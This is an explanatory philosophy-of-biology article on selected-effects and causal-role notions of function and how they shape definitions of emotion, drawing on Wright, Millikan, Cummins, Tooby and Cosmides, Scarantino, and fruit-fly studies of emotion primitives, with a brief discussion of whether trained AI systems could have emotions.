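# Selected-effects and causal-role functions in the definition of emotion

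## What do "selected-effects" and "causal-role" function mean?

Many theories define emotions by their function. On these theories, a state is fear because of what it does for the creature that has it, perhaps getting it out of danger, regardless of what the state feels like or consists of. But philosophers of biology use the word "function" in two senses, and the meaning of such a definition depends on which one its author intends. A *selected-effects function* is the effect of a trait or state that explains, through past selection, why it exists or persists. A *causal-role function* is the contribution that a part or state makes to a capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of its history. The two functions coincide in most familiar cases. They may differ for an emotion that selection never favoured, and they do differ for anything without an evolutionary past, such as an imagined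 person who forms by chance or an AI system.

### The heart and its noise

A beating heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but physiologists call only the pumping its function. The philosopher Carl Hempel used this example in 1959 to show that "function" cannot just mean "effect". He proposed that a part's functions are the effects it has that keep the organism in proper working order.

Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected that the definition is circular, because an organism is in proper working order just when it performs its functions properly. Reading "proper working order" as "alive and healthy" does not help much. In certain salmon, the sex organs have a function even though their working kills the animal. Other effects contribute to health without being functions. Adrenalin speeds up metabolism, which helps overweight people lose harmful fat, and heart sounds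 contribute to health because doctors listen to them.

### Selected effects

Larry Wright's answer, in the 1973 article "Functions", turned on why the heart is there at all. The function of X is Z, Wright proposed, if and only if

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Pumping meets both conditions. The thumping noise meets only the first, because it is not the reason vertebrates have hearts. Wright left the meaning of "because" very open so that the formula would cover artifacts as well as organs, and creationist as well as evolutionary biology.

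Wright's formula, which says that a thing's function is a consequence of it that explains why it is there, turned out to be too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a man who grips an electrified pole. The current runs through him because he is holding on, and he is still holding on because the current stops him from letting go. By the formula, the function of his grip is to let the current through. Wright conceded the case and later required the consequence to be beneficial. Requiring a function to be an actual consequence also causes trouble. A heart that cannot pump does not circulate blood, so it is hard to see how it could have that function and fail at it.

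Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid both problems by specifying that the "because" refers to selection and that the relevant effects are past ones. In Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), an item has the function F, roughly, if it was copied from earlier items that did F partly because of the copied features, and if it exists because those items did F. Your heart has the function of pumping because your ancestors' hearts pumped, which helped spread the genes that build hearts. Millikan adds a clause for items produced by things that already have functions, and counts artifacts, customs and learned behaviour among the things with proper functions.

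Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, limits the definition to biology, where a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. For physiology, Neander more fully defines an organ's function as what organs of that type did to raise the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives), which led to selection of the genotype behind the organ. The present organ need not do anything to have this function. Selected-effects functions are also called "etiological functions", from the Greek for cause, or "proper functions".

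Philosophers dispute how far this is still Wright's idea. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, reads much of the literature after 1973 as refining it, but notes that several writers resist that reading. Millikan, one of them, sees "no overlap at all", arguing that Wright's "because" does not refer to causal history.

One objection to the selected-effects account is that selection can't be part of what "function" means, because William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that the account is a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, and not an analysis of what people have in mind. People could refer to water before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Neander thinks Millikan gives up too much, and defends conceptual analysis but applies it to the concept that biologists use, which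 evolutionary theory has shaped.

### Causal roles

Cummins argues that in science we cite functions to explain how a larger system manages to do something. He rejects the assumption, common to Hempel and Wright, that we state a thing's function to explain why it is there. An assembly line can turn out a finished product because each worker on it can do some simpler task and the tasks are done in the right order. A worker can do many other things, but their function on the line is the task we have to mention to explain how the line makes the product.

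Cummins turns this into a schema. A part *x* has the function of φ-ing in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of the system's capacity to ψ, exactly when *x* can φ in *s* and *A* correctly explains the capacity to ψ partly by citing this fact. For the heart, the letters stand for the following:

- *x*, the part: the heart
- φ, the activity: pumping
- *s*, the containing system: the circulatory system
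- ψ, the capacity to explain: transporting food, oxygen and wastes
- *A*, the analysis: the physiologist's account of how the heart and the other parts together achieve this transport

It sounds wrong to call the heart a noise-maker because the thumping plays no part in *A*, not because of anything about the heart itself. If a psychologist explained one of our dispositions by the steady thump in our chests, Cummins would accept that the heart functions as a noise-maker relative to that explanation.

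Cummins also considers a more awkward analysis. The whole circulatory system makes a throbbing sound, and the heart's changing rate explains the sound's changing tempo. This is true and seems to fit the schema, but Cummins replies that it only breaks a noise down into other noises and so explains almost nothing. An analysis is worth having to the extent that the capacities it cites are simpler than the one it explains and different in kind, and that their organisation is complex. Because these are matters of degree, Cummins admits that whether it is appropriate to speak of functions is also a matter of degree. This has led many critics to think that the causal-role account attributes functions too easily.

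(Readers who go back to the 1975 paper should know that Cummins uses the phrase "selected-effects" there for theories like Hempel's, which pick out some of a part's effects as its functions. Natural selection has nothing to do with that use.)

### Where the two part company

Both accounts give a healthy heart the same function. They differ when a mutation gives a single animal an enzyme that breaks down a poison in its food. The enzyme has a causal-role function from the first meal, relative to an analysis of how the animal copes with its diet, but it has no selected-effects function because no ancestor had it. Enzymes of this type acquire a selected-effects function later, when descendants have them because earlier copies broke down the poison. Critics object that nobody can say when this happens.

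Organs that have lost their use raise the reverse problem. Selection favoured the forelimbs of the emu's ancestors for flight. Emus do not fly, so it seems right that their wings have no causal-role function in flight. But a simple selected-effects account implies that the wings are still for flying and that every emu's wings are defective. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith fixed this in the 1990s by counting only recent selection.

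With that repair, the two notions give the same result for emus, but they can still give different results for pigeons. Cummins imagines that flying no longer helps pigeons to maintain their species, perhaps because food is plentiful, predators are few and flight only wastes energy. The pigeons still fly, and their wings are still part of the explanation of how they do it, so the wings keep their causal-role function. On the repaired historical account, the wings should lose their function of enabling flight once selection for flight has been absent for long enough.

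The malformed heart is the case that matters most for emotions. In Cummins's schema, something has the function of pumping only if it can pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) concludes that, on this view, a heart with a hole in its septum, the wall that divides it, lacks the function of pumping if it cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life. Millikan disagrees. She thinks pumping is clearly the function of a diseased heart that cannot pump, just as opening cans is the function of a can opener that cannot open them.

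*Malfunction* is the failure of a part or state to do what it is supposed to do, and its selected-effects function determines what that is. History determines what the heart is for, so a heart that can't do it now still has that function and is malfunctioning. If a pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin and secretes none, it is malfunctioning, but nothing follows about what anybody ought to do.

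A defender of causal-role functions who wants to speak of malfunction has to get the standard from somewhere else, and the natural candidate is what most hearts do. Millikan answers that typical performance can itself be failure, since the typical mating display may attract no mate. Appealing to what a part would do under normal conditions doesn't help either. Being under water is normal for a shark but not for a mouse, and if "normal" meant "average", we could change what is normal for mice by throwing all but one of them into outer space. Millikan argues that we still have to look at history to say which conditions are normal.

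Cummins does not accept that an account of function has to include malfunction, and Paul Davies and Arno Wouters argue that malfunction is not an important part of how biologists ascribe functions. Davies also denies that the historical account can explain malfunction. He argues that if something counts as a heart only by its function, then something that cannot perform that function is not a heart, and so cannot be a malfunctioning heart. Ema Sullivan-Bissett responds by classifying traits partly by their structure. Neander, in later work with Rosenberg, does so by descent, through the mechanisms of inheritance that link a trait to its ancestors. If either reply works, something can count as a heart without pumping.

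People who use the two notions are often asking different questions, such as why vertebrates have hearts or how blood gets round the body. Cummins's example is the contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels water from single-celled organisms in fresh water. A biologist who says its function is to expel water may be explaining how the organism avoids bursting or how organisms of this kind have survived. Cummins thinks the explanation of survival depends on the explanation of the mechanism, because the sac helps the organism survive only through what it does.

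Cummins denies that either explanation shows why a given organism has the sac. Marine species with no surplus water have it too. Mutations arise regardless of their usefulness, and selection can only weed out the failures. Defenders of selected effects disagree about whether selection is merely a filter of this kind or plays a more creative part in producing traits.

Biologists may well need both notions of function. Millikan in effect accepts this when she separates *the function of* a thing from what it *functions as*. For example, clouds are not for anything, but they function as rain producers in the water cycle, and Cummins's schema captures this role well.

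### Functionalism about the mind

Causal-role function is easy to confuse with *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a particular kind of mental state is what it does, not what it is made of. A functionalist about pain might hold that pain is whatever state typically results from bodily damage and causes wincing, distress and attempts to escape. On this view, any state that plays this role in an octopus or a machine is pain, whatever its physical makeup.

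Functionalism resembles Cummins's account. Cummins thinks that substantially the same explanation might account for both a person's and a machine's capacity to solve a problem, because in such cases the organisation of the parts explains more than their physics does. But this is a claim about how to explain a capacity, whereas functionalism is a claim about what a mental state *is*. Someone can accept that fear has a causal role in escape and still believe that the way it feels is what makes it fear. A causal-role definition of fear therefore needs functionalism as well as Cummins's notion of function.

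Functionalism leaves open which sense of "function" belongs in the definition of emotion, so a functionalist need not choose Cummins's. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, describes "teleo-functional" accounts of types of mental state, in which a function is a job or office that its holder may perform well or badly.

### What it is to define an emotion

Anyone defining emotion must also choose what the definition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) distinguishes two aims. A *descriptive* definition should match ordinary use of the word, which is untidy. People find fear a better example of an emotion than awe, and they disagree about whether boredom is one. A *prescriptive* definition should pick out a category about which scientists or philosophers can make interesting generalisations, even if it conflicts with some ordinary intuitions.

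The two aims would coincide if the things we call emotions had enough in common, but it is not obvious that they do. They include episodes, such as panic, and dispositions, such as hostility. Many species have fear, while schadenfreude is exclusively human. Most theorists look for a definition that is useful in research and departs from ordinary usage only where necessary, but the field has no agreed rule for balancing the two.

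What can refute a definition depends on its aim. If a selected-effects definition of fear is meant to capture ordinary usage, then an imaginary creature that has no history of selection, but that everyone would unhesitatingly describe as afraid, counts against it. Millikan holds that imaginary cases do not count against a theoretical definition, just as imagining a world in which water turns out not to be H2O does not refute the definition of water as H2O. An actual emotion with no history of selection would be harder to dismiss, whichever aim one has.

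Emotion theorists also disagree about which part of an emotion is essential. Suppose a grizzly bear appears on your path. You judge it dangerous, your heart races, you feel dreadful, your jaw drops, you are inclined to run, and you can attend to nothing else. In the *feeling* tradition, the emotion is the conscious experience. William James, the tradition's best-known modern representative, argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes as they occur. In the *evaluative* tradition, fear is, or involves, an appraisal of the bear as dangerous. In the *motivational* tradition, fear is a distinctive state of being moved to act, in this case to get away. Each view has counterexamples, and recent theories often combine the three approaches.

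Either notion of function can be used within any of these traditions. For example, a theorist who thinks fear is an urge to escape may mean an urge that selection favoured because running away kept our ancestors alive. Or the theorist may mean whatever state now leads a creature from noticing a threat to avoiding it, however the creature came to have that state.

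## Why do some theories define emotions by what they were selected to do?

Theorists who define emotions by what they were selected to do often start from a problem of coordination. Fear changes many things in an animal at once, and the changes fit together. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, think emotions function to coordinate such changes.

### Programs that run other programs

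*Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* (Cosmides and Tooby 2000) describes the mind as a set of specialised programs for tasks such as finding food, recognising faces, managing sleep and watching for predators. Some of these programs conflict. For example, a program that sends someone to sleep could kill them if it ran when they needed to flee a lion. Other problems need several programs at once, as when escape takes both a change in heart rate and sharper hearing. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that our ancestors needed "superordinate" programs to switch other programs on and off and adjust their settings, and that emotions are these programs.

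Selection could not build such a program for every situation. Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, require that the situation

- recurred among our ancestors,
- could not be handled without coordination,
- had a rich and reliable structure,
- gave recognisable cues, and
- made mistakes costly to reproduction.

A predator's ambush meets all five conditions. Unexpected good luck has much less structure, so joy involves fewer specialised adjustments than fear does.

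Their main example is being alone at night and possibly stalked. A circuit that detects situations picks up cues of a predator, human or animal, and the emotion program sends out a signal. Each mechanism that receives the signal has its own rules for responding to it. Tooby and Cosmides list ten kinds of change:

1. You suddenly hear creaks and rustling that you would normally ignore. You need less evidence to react as if there were a threat, so you catch more real threats and have more false alarms.
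2. Safety becomes far more important than your other goals. You are no longer hungry, you stop thinking about how to charm a potential mate, and you feel less pain.
3. You look for different information, such as where your child is and who could protect you.
4. You sort the world into dangerous and safe. A familiar path now seems dangerous, and a closet or the branches of a tree may strike you as a hiding place.
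5. You search your memory for different things, such as where you once climbed a tree.
6. You may cry out in alarm or be unable to speak, and your face may take on an expression of fear.
7. You draw specialised inferences. If there is a lion, the direction of its gaze tells you whether it has seen you, which may determine whether you freeze or bolt.
8. You learn differently. A real ambush may change your responses for the rest of your life, as in post-traumatic stress disorder.
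9. Blood leaves your digestive tract and your adrenalin spikes. Your heart speeds up or slows down, depending on whether the situation favours flight or immobility.
10. You become readier to hide, flee, defend yourself or stay still, depending on the threat.

On this account, the program contains instructions for all ten, so fear is not just a feeling, an appraisal or a bodily reaction. Tooby and Cosmides do not require a conscious feeling, because people often behave as if they have an emotion while denying that they feel it. They also suspect that the everyday word "fear" covers several programs, of which fear of being stalked is only one.

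They describe an emotion as a bet. The program produces the response that worked best on average for our ancestors, so it may fail in a particular case, and may even fail regularly once the world changes. In their account of sexual jealousy, violence or the threat of it drove off rivals often enough that selection favoured a readiness for combat. Police and prisons have since made such violence a bad idea, but the program still produces that readiness.

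### Definition or explanation of origins?

A theorist can accept this account of where fear came from without making it part of the definition of fear. Tooby and Cosmides seem to include it in the definition, since they write that "mechanism orchestration is the function that defines the emotions". They also classify emotions as adaptations, by which they mean functional machinery that selection built. In an earlier paper, *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they say that a trait that solved no problem in the ancestral environment is not an adaptation, however useful it is today. On this reading, nothing without a history of selection could have an emotion.

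But they also write, in both handbook chapters, that a "characteristic configuration" of a person's mechanisms defines the state of fear. A creature's configuration depends only on its present state, so a creature with no ancestors would have the right one if it had all ten changes, linked in the right way. It would lack the adaptation, so it would be afraid on this definition but not on the historical one. Tooby and Cosmides had little reason to choose between the two, because the animals they study have both the configuration and the adaptation. The historical reading fits their method better, because their instructions for characterising an emotion begin with the recurrent situation and the adaptive problem, and only then turn to cues and mechanisms.

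The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse is less committed to a definition. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Emotions*, Nesse (1990) proposes that emotions can be explained as specialised states, shaped by natural selection, that increase fitness in specific situations. He treats the features of an emotion as possible design features and looks for the problem they would solve. On his account, subtypes of fear correspond to different kinds of threat, happiness and sadness to the changes that would help in favourable and unfavourable circumstances, and the social emotions to the difficulties of exchanging favours. In *Fear and Fitness*, Marks and Nesse (1994) compare each emotion to a computer program designed for a particular fitness task, such as romantic love for courtship. Nesse includes selection in his description of emotions in order to explain them, so someone could accept his explanation and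 still think that fear would be the same emotion without this evolutionary history.

In *Disgust*, Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues (2013) use evolved functions to determine how many kinds of disgust their model contains. They distinguish the evolved function of disgust from the information processing that carries it out. Researchers widely agree that disgust evolved to keep us away from sources of disease, but this does not obviously explain why people are disgusted by incest or by a cheat. Tybur and colleagues therefore add two functions, regulating decisions about mates and about morality. For each function, they propose a separate system that takes in the relevant information and handles the trade-offs. Distinguishing function from processing, however, leaves open whether a system that processed the same information but had no evolutionary history would count as disgust.

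The philosopher Andrea Scarantino explicitly includes selection in his definition of emotion. In *The Motivational Theory of Emotions* (2014), he imagines two men who find an escaped tiger at a circus. Both believe it is dangerous, want to get away, and run. Twin Matt, a marine trained not to become afraid, remembers where the exit is and picks up a small child on the way. When he finds the door locked, he recalls that standing still is the best defence and does so. Regular Matt, a bank worker, sweats, forgets the exit and tramples the child. He has seen the same advice about standing still but cannot bring himself to follow it, and climbs a small tree within the tiger's reach.

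The two men have the same relevant beliefs and desires, so these cannot explain Regular Matt's fear. Scarantino, developing the work of the psychologist Nico Frijda, argues that a tendency to avoid the tiger has taken control of Regular Matt. This tendency interrupts whatever else he is doing, limits the information he can use and prepares his body for action. An emotion is a system that gives some goals priority in this way.

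Scarantino uses function to explain what an emotion is about, since priority alone does not explain this. He defines an emotion as a control system of this kind that has the function of achieving a certain goal while correlating with a certain type of circumstance. For fear, the goal is one's own safety and the circumstance is danger. For guilt, the goal is to make up for flawed behaviour and the circumstance is a moral transgression. Scarantino specifies that he means "function" in the historical sense. Fear has its function because reaching safety in the presence of danger explains why fear was selected for. The same history is meant to explain why fear is *about* danger, an idea Scarantino takes from teleosemantics, the family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function. His 2005 dissertation, *Explicating Emotions*, for which Millikan was the outside reader, contains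 an earlier version of the theory that already relied on a "proper function" in this way.

### What the history is supposed to add

Selection explains why the parts of an emotion occur together, which is one reason to put it into the definition. Sharp hearing, loss of appetite and readiness to run have little in common except that they are useful together when something is hunting you. If our ancestors who had this combination left more descendants, that explains why we have it. Tooby and Cosmides think there is no alternative, because natural selection is the only process that introduces functional organisation into organisms.

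A theory that doesn't appeal to history would have to explain in some other way why the parts of an emotion cluster. It could point to a present mechanism, such as a signal that reaches all the parts, but this wouldn't explain why the signal reaches those parts and not others. Psychological constructionists, who think we assemble emotions from ingredients that are not specific to emotion, offer another explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Russell attributes the correlations among the parts to a variety of independent causes. Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that being afraid amounts to categorising an unpleasant and highly aroused state as fear.

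Constructionists also argue that the parts of an emotion correlate only weakly, so there is less clustering to explain than evolutionary theorists assume. This is a serious problem for theories on which each emotion sets off a fixed cascade of facial, bodily and behavioural responses. It is less serious for Tooby and Cosmides, who expect a frightened person's heart to speed up in one kind of danger and slow down in another, or for Scarantino, who expects one goal to lead to many different actions. Even if selection explains the clustering, a further argument is needed to make selection part of the definition of an emotion, since we can explain why a hawk has a hooked beak without making the explanation part of what a hooked beak is.

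Defining emotions by what they were selected to do also separates their functions from their side effects. Fear gets people out of danger, for example, but repeated stress wears out their bodies. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish adaptations from random noise and from byproducts, which exist because they are tied to something that was selected. They count sexual jealousy as an adaptation, physical deterioration under stress as arguably a byproduct of the fight-or-flight system, and inherited extremes such as morbid jealousy as probably noise. They tell these apart by how closely a trait's design matches an ancestral problem.

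This distinction can be hard to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, evolutionary psychologists are more willing than some other emotion theorists to accept, on plausibility alone, that an emotion solved an evolutionary problem. *Evaluating distinct evolutionary theories of disgust*, published by Emotion Researcher, compares two accounts of what disgust evolved to do. In it, Tybur's side attributes four functions to the rival account of Paul Rozin, Jonathan Haidt and Clark McCauley: defending against pathogens, which both accounts accept; neutralising the supposed threat of being reminded that we are animals; maintaining social distinctiveness; and protecting the social order. If selected functions define disgust, the two sides disagree about what disgust is as well as how it evolved.

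Anyone who defines emotions without appealing to their selection history has to say which of their present effects matter. Fear contributes to our capacity to escape predators, but it may also contribute to our tendency to fall ill under prolonged stress, and on Cummins's account it can have a function relative to either. A causal-role theorist who thinks only escape belongs in the definition of fear needs a reason for choosing that capacity.

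Finally, defining an emotion by its selected function helps explain how it can malfunction. Scarantino calls fear "defective" when it puts safety first without the danger that explains why this response was selected for. If we define fear only by what it now does, it is harder to say what has gone wrong with someone terrified of a harmless spider, since their fear may be very effective at making them avoid it.

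However, evolutionary theorists would not all describe such cases in the same way. Tooby and Cosmides consider a tree that might hide a leopard. Even if the tree is 98 per cent likely to be safe, a well-designed rule will usually make you avoid it, because a detour uses only a few calories and a leopard could kill you. At those odds, 49 out of 50 fears of such trees are false alarms, but the program that produces them is working exactly as selection built it. Scarantino's standard would count all 49 as defective. The two views are compatible if we distinguish an episode of fear from the system that produces it, because an episode can fail to track danger even when nothing is wrong with the system. An emotion can also do harm without any malfunction, as when a man's jealousy lands him in prison although his jealousy program may be in perfect working order.

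A theory that doesn't appeal to selection history might judge an emotion's success by the creature's own goals. Millikan rejects typical performance as a standard for organs, and it looks no better for fear, because fear of a tree would typically be a false alarm.

### The historical obstacle

If selection is part of the definition of emotion, it matters for AI systems, which acquire their abilities through training. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts a system's internal settings to improve its performance. No ancestor of the system ever had to escape a predator. The *historical obstacle* is the argument that such systems therefore cannot have emotions. For fear, it goes as follows:

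1. A state is fear only if it has a certain selected-effects function, such as achieving safety in the presence of danger.
2. Only biological evolution can give a state that function.
3. Trained AI systems have no evolutionary history.
4. Therefore, no state of a trained AI system is fear.

If the premises are true, a machine's state does not qualify as fear just by having similar effects, however close the similarity. Tooby and Cosmides argue similarly in their 1990 paper that a drill press is not an adaptation because it was absent from the ancestral environment, even though it is efficient, precise and specialised, and may even help its users to reproduce. They add that it is irrelevant that the press is an artifact, and that the handaxes of *Homo erectus* might qualify as adaptations. By the same reasoning, a machine would lack fear because of its history rather than because someone built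 it.

The argument has two weak points. The first is premise 1, since anyone who thinks that the present configuration is enough for fear can reject it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a theory of this kind in 1967. Scarantino, in a later handbook chapter, *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, explains that Simon linked emotion to an "interrupt system", which monitors the environment for urgent needs and replaces the current goal when it finds one. Simon concluded that any information-processing system, including an artificial one, could in principle have emotional controls. This is close to Scarantino's own view that emotions give some goals priority over others. But Simon's theory does not require the interrupt system to have been selected for anything, so an artificial system's history would not prevent it from having emotions.

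Premise 2 is the second weak point. Millikan, unlike Neander, does not confine selected-effects functions to biology, and Scarantino's definition allows for cultural as well as natural selection. Someone could therefore accept premise 1 and still think that an AI system might have fear, if training is a kind of selection and it favoured the state for the right effects. A state that training favoured only because it helped predict the next word would not yet have the function of achieving safety.

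## Can emotions be defined by what they do now?

Anyone who rejects the first premise of the historical obstacle has to say what, other than a history of selection, makes a state fear. Neuroscientists who study insects face a practical version of this problem. They can switch particular neurons in a fruit fly on and off, but the fly cannot tell them how it feels, and it has no amygdala, a brain structure that mammals need for normal fear. Darwin was sure that insects express anger and terror, but he had little evidence beyond his own intuition.

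Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, suggest a way to study emotion in such animals. They treat an emotion as a central state, meaning a state of the nervous system that certain stimuli trigger and that causes behaviour, bodily changes and, at least in humans, feelings. They ask whether flies have central states with the general features that fear shares with other emotions, rather than whether flies have fear. They call these features *emotion primitives*. They assume that the features evolved, but a researcher can check for each one without knowing anything about an animal's ancestors.

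### Four emotion primitives

*Persistence* means that a state outlasts the stimulus that set it off, whereas a simple reflex ends almost as soon as its stimulus does. After a threat, a person's heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones can stay high for many minutes. Researchers measure persistence by timing how long behaviour stays different after the stimulus ends. For example, repeated puffs of air make flies more active for some time afterwards, and dopamine controls how long this lasts. In another experiment that Anderson and Adolphs describe, researchers briefly used light to activate a specific set of neurons in male flies, and the flies kept up their courtship song for minutes.

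*Scalability* means that the state comes in degrees, as when annoyance grows into anger and then rage. Researchers can vary how strong or frequent a stimulus is and see whether the response grows. The kind of behaviour may change too. An octopus camouflages itself from a distant threat, but squirts ink and jets away when the threat comes close. Reflexes can also vary in strength, since a harder tap on the knee produces a bigger kick. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, therefore oversimplifies when he contrasts scalability with reflexes, which he describes as "all or none". The difference is that growing fear can change the behaviour from hiding to flight, while a harder tap only makes the kick bigger.

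*Examining affective structure in chickens* points out that one punishment may have a mild but long-lasting effect and another a powerful but brief one, so researchers have to measure an effect's strength and duration separately.

*Valence* is whether a state is positive or negative, which in animals usually means whether it leads them to approach something or avoid it. In one common test, researchers give an animal a pleasant or unpleasant experience in a particular chamber and see whether it later seeks out that chamber or stays away. Crayfish come to prefer a place where they have had cocaine. Anderson and Adolphs also draw on Darwin's principle that opposite emotions produce opposite behaviour. A male fly holds one wing out horizontally to court a female, but raises both wings to threaten a rival. But opposite expressions do not always indicate opposite valence. In people, fear widens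 the eyes and nostrils and disgust narrows them, though both are unpleasant. Valence also does little to separate emotions from reflexes. Pulling your hand off a hot stove is avoidance too, and Adolphs now counts valence among the features that emotions inherited from reflexes.

*Generalization* partly means that a state carries over from one situation to another. After researchers shook honeybees vigorously, the bees responded "pessimistically" to an ambiguous odour, as if it signalled something bad. Generalization also means that the state can have many different causes and has many different effects, unlike a knee-jerk, which has one kind of each. Adolphs calls this a "fan-in/fan-out" architecture. A tiger, a person with a gun or a hallucination can frighten you, and you may then hide, run or fight. Learning adds causes. A mouse that repeatedly gets an electric shock after a tone comes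 to fear the tone. It may jump at the shock but freeze at the tone, so it has not simply attached an old reflex to a new trigger.

### Flies under a passing shadow

In *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State*, Gibson and colleagues (2015) tested whether flies' reactions to an overhead threat have these features. They confined flies in an arena and repeatedly passed a dark paddle over it to mimic a predator's shadow. Caltech's account of the study, *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions*, describes one fly that jumped, froze and then suddenly fled about five seconds later. Repeated shadows made the flies run faster and hop more, and the flies stayed agitated after the shadows stopped.

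The team also let hungry flies gather on a patch of food. The shadows drove the flies off the food, and they ran around the arena for several seconds before coming back. The more shadows there had been, the longer the flies stayed away. Gibson and colleagues think this response suggests both negative valence and generalization, because the threat interfered with feeding.

The results fit a model in which the fly has an internal state that works as a "leaky integrator". It adds up exposure to the shadows but steadily loses part of the total, like a bucket with a hole in it. In the simplest model of this kind, each shadow raises the level *x* by a fixed amount, and between shadows *x* falls at a rate proportional to its current value:

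d*x*/d*t* = −*x*/τ

Here τ determines how slowly the level drains. Suppose each shadow adds 1 and half the level drains away before the next shadow. The level is then 1 just after the first shadow, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and it can never exceed 2. If the fly returns to its food when the level has fallen to 0.5, it waits one interval after a single shadow, about 1.6 intervals after two shadows, and almost two intervals after a long series. So a single variable can explain both why more shadows agitate the flies more and why the flies then take longer to calm down.

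This is good evidence against a simple reflex, which would produce the same response to each shadow and have no lasting effect. The evidence for generalization is weaker. A fly that jumps whenever a shadow passes will leave its food whether or not it is in a state that affects feeding, so only its delay in returning is much evidence of such a state. Stronger evidence would be a threat that changed how the fly reacted to something unrelated, as when someone who has just heard gunfire jumps at a car backfiring. Flies do react this way after a mechanical threat, temporarily avoiding a visual object they would otherwise ignore. Gibson says the work cannot show whether flies have feelings.

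Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, tried a wider range of treatments. They put each fly alone in a circular arena one centimetre across and tracked it for ten minutes. They took the amount of walking as a sign of arousal and closeness to the wall as a sign of negative valence, because anxious rodents keep to the walls of an open space. After a day of isolation, starvation and constant shaking, male flies walked more and kept closer to the wall. A day with food and other flies, including twenty virgin females, returned both measures to their starting levels. When the team only tapped the flies' container, the effects had gone by the next test, 30 minutes later. Unlike stress, activating neurons related to reward made flies keep to the wall less.

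### The state behind the behaviour

These experiments measure behaviour, but for Anderson and Adolphs the emotion is the state that causes the behaviour. To show that such a state exists, researchers have to interfere with it. Anderson and Adolphs take the fly's body clock as their model. Mutations in the clock's central machinery changed many daily rhythms together, whereas mutations in the machinery specific to one rhythm changed only that rhythm. Likewise, altering a central emotion state should alter its various effects in parallel. One small cluster of neurons in flies seems to pass this test for aggression, since activating or inhibiting the neurons changed several distinct aggressive behaviours in the same direction.

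Recordings from mouse brains suggest how such a state could both persist and vary in strength. Neuroscientists have found an approximate "line attractor" in the hypothalamus that represents an aggressive state. An attractor is a pattern of activity into which a network settles. A line attractor has a continuous row of resting points, so activity can settle at any of many levels and stay there without further input. Similarly, a ball pushed along a level gutter stops in a new place, but if it is pushed up the side, it rolls back down. An encounter with a rival could move the mouse's brain activity along the line, and its new position would represent how aggressive the mouse now is. An ideal line attractor is like an integrator with no leak, and an approximate one leaks slowly. Adolphs cites evidence from rodents that oxytocin and vasopressin, which are slow-acting chemical signals, help to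 maintain such persistent activity.

### What alien scientists would infer

In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, Adolphs and Andler (2018) imagine that skilled alien scientists land on Earth with none of our concepts of the mind, not even that of conscious experience. The aliens could explain some of the movements they see as reflexes, but to explain more complex behaviour they would have to posit internal states they could not observe directly. Adolphs and Andler think that one class of these states would roughly match what we call emotions, although the aliens might divide it up differently and have no separate categories for fear and sadness.

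The aliens ignore feelings but have access to everything else we use to recognise emotions in others, such as facial expressions, movements and hormones. Adolphs and Andler think that feelings are probably important and that science will eventually have to explain them. They set feelings aside for now because there is no agreed way to measure them in creatures that cannot talk. They also doubt that feelings can distinguish emotions from other states, since hunger and pain, like fear, are unpleasant and move us to act.

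Their provisional list of features is longer than the one from 2014. Besides the four primitives, it includes:

- an appraisal of the stimulus
- effects on the whole organism
- a tendency to break in on whatever the creature is doing, with some room for regulation
- expressions that can communicate the emotion to others.

An emotion should have most of these features but need not have them all.

Adolphs and Andler suggest that the best single mark of an emotion may be "semiflexibility", which combines persistence, generalization and automaticity. A reflex has one kind of input, one kind of output and a fixed, very short duration. Deliberate action has no preset limit on any of these. Emotions are in between. They have a limited range of innate triggers, which learning can greatly extend, and they produce a limited range of behaviour for a limited time. Adolphs and Andler compare them to the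 "scripts" of early AI research. A restaurant script allowed for many kinds of restaurant and many ways of behaving in one, but events still took a typical course. Critics thought scripts were too restrictive to model thinking in general, but Adolphs and Andler think that degree of restriction is about right for emotion.

Herbert Simon's interrupt system helps to explain why a creature would be better off with less than full flexibility. A grazing antelope does many things that help it survive, but it has to drop them when it sees a lion. Adolphs and Andler borrow Simon's idea and think that emotions take control when a creature's usual behavior would no longer work. According to Scarantino, Simon thought that an urgent need could arise from, for example, a loud noise that signals danger, intense hunger, or the memory of a vicious insult. The interruption also increases bodily arousal, which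 we may feel.

Simon extended his account to any information processor but claimed only a "close connection" between interruption and much of what we call emotional behaviour. An ordinary computer interrupts one task to handle another many times a second, and nobody considers this fear.

### Hunger, pain and a thermostat

Hunger has all four primitives. It lasts, comes in degrees, is unpleasant and has many effects, such as making flies more sensitive to sugar. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues found that two days of starvation made flies walk more and keep closer to the wall, just as two days of isolation did. They attribute some of the extra walking to the hyperactivity that starvation is known to cause in flies, but these two measures alone are not enough to distinguish a hungry fly from a frightened one.

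Some theorists put hunger and fear in the same category. Anderson and Adolphs use hunger as an example of an internal state that changes perception, and note that some researchers call it a "homeostatic emotion". In 1969 the psychologist Dalbir Bindra classed both as "central motive states", which make an animal attend to certain things and prepare it for certain kinds of action.

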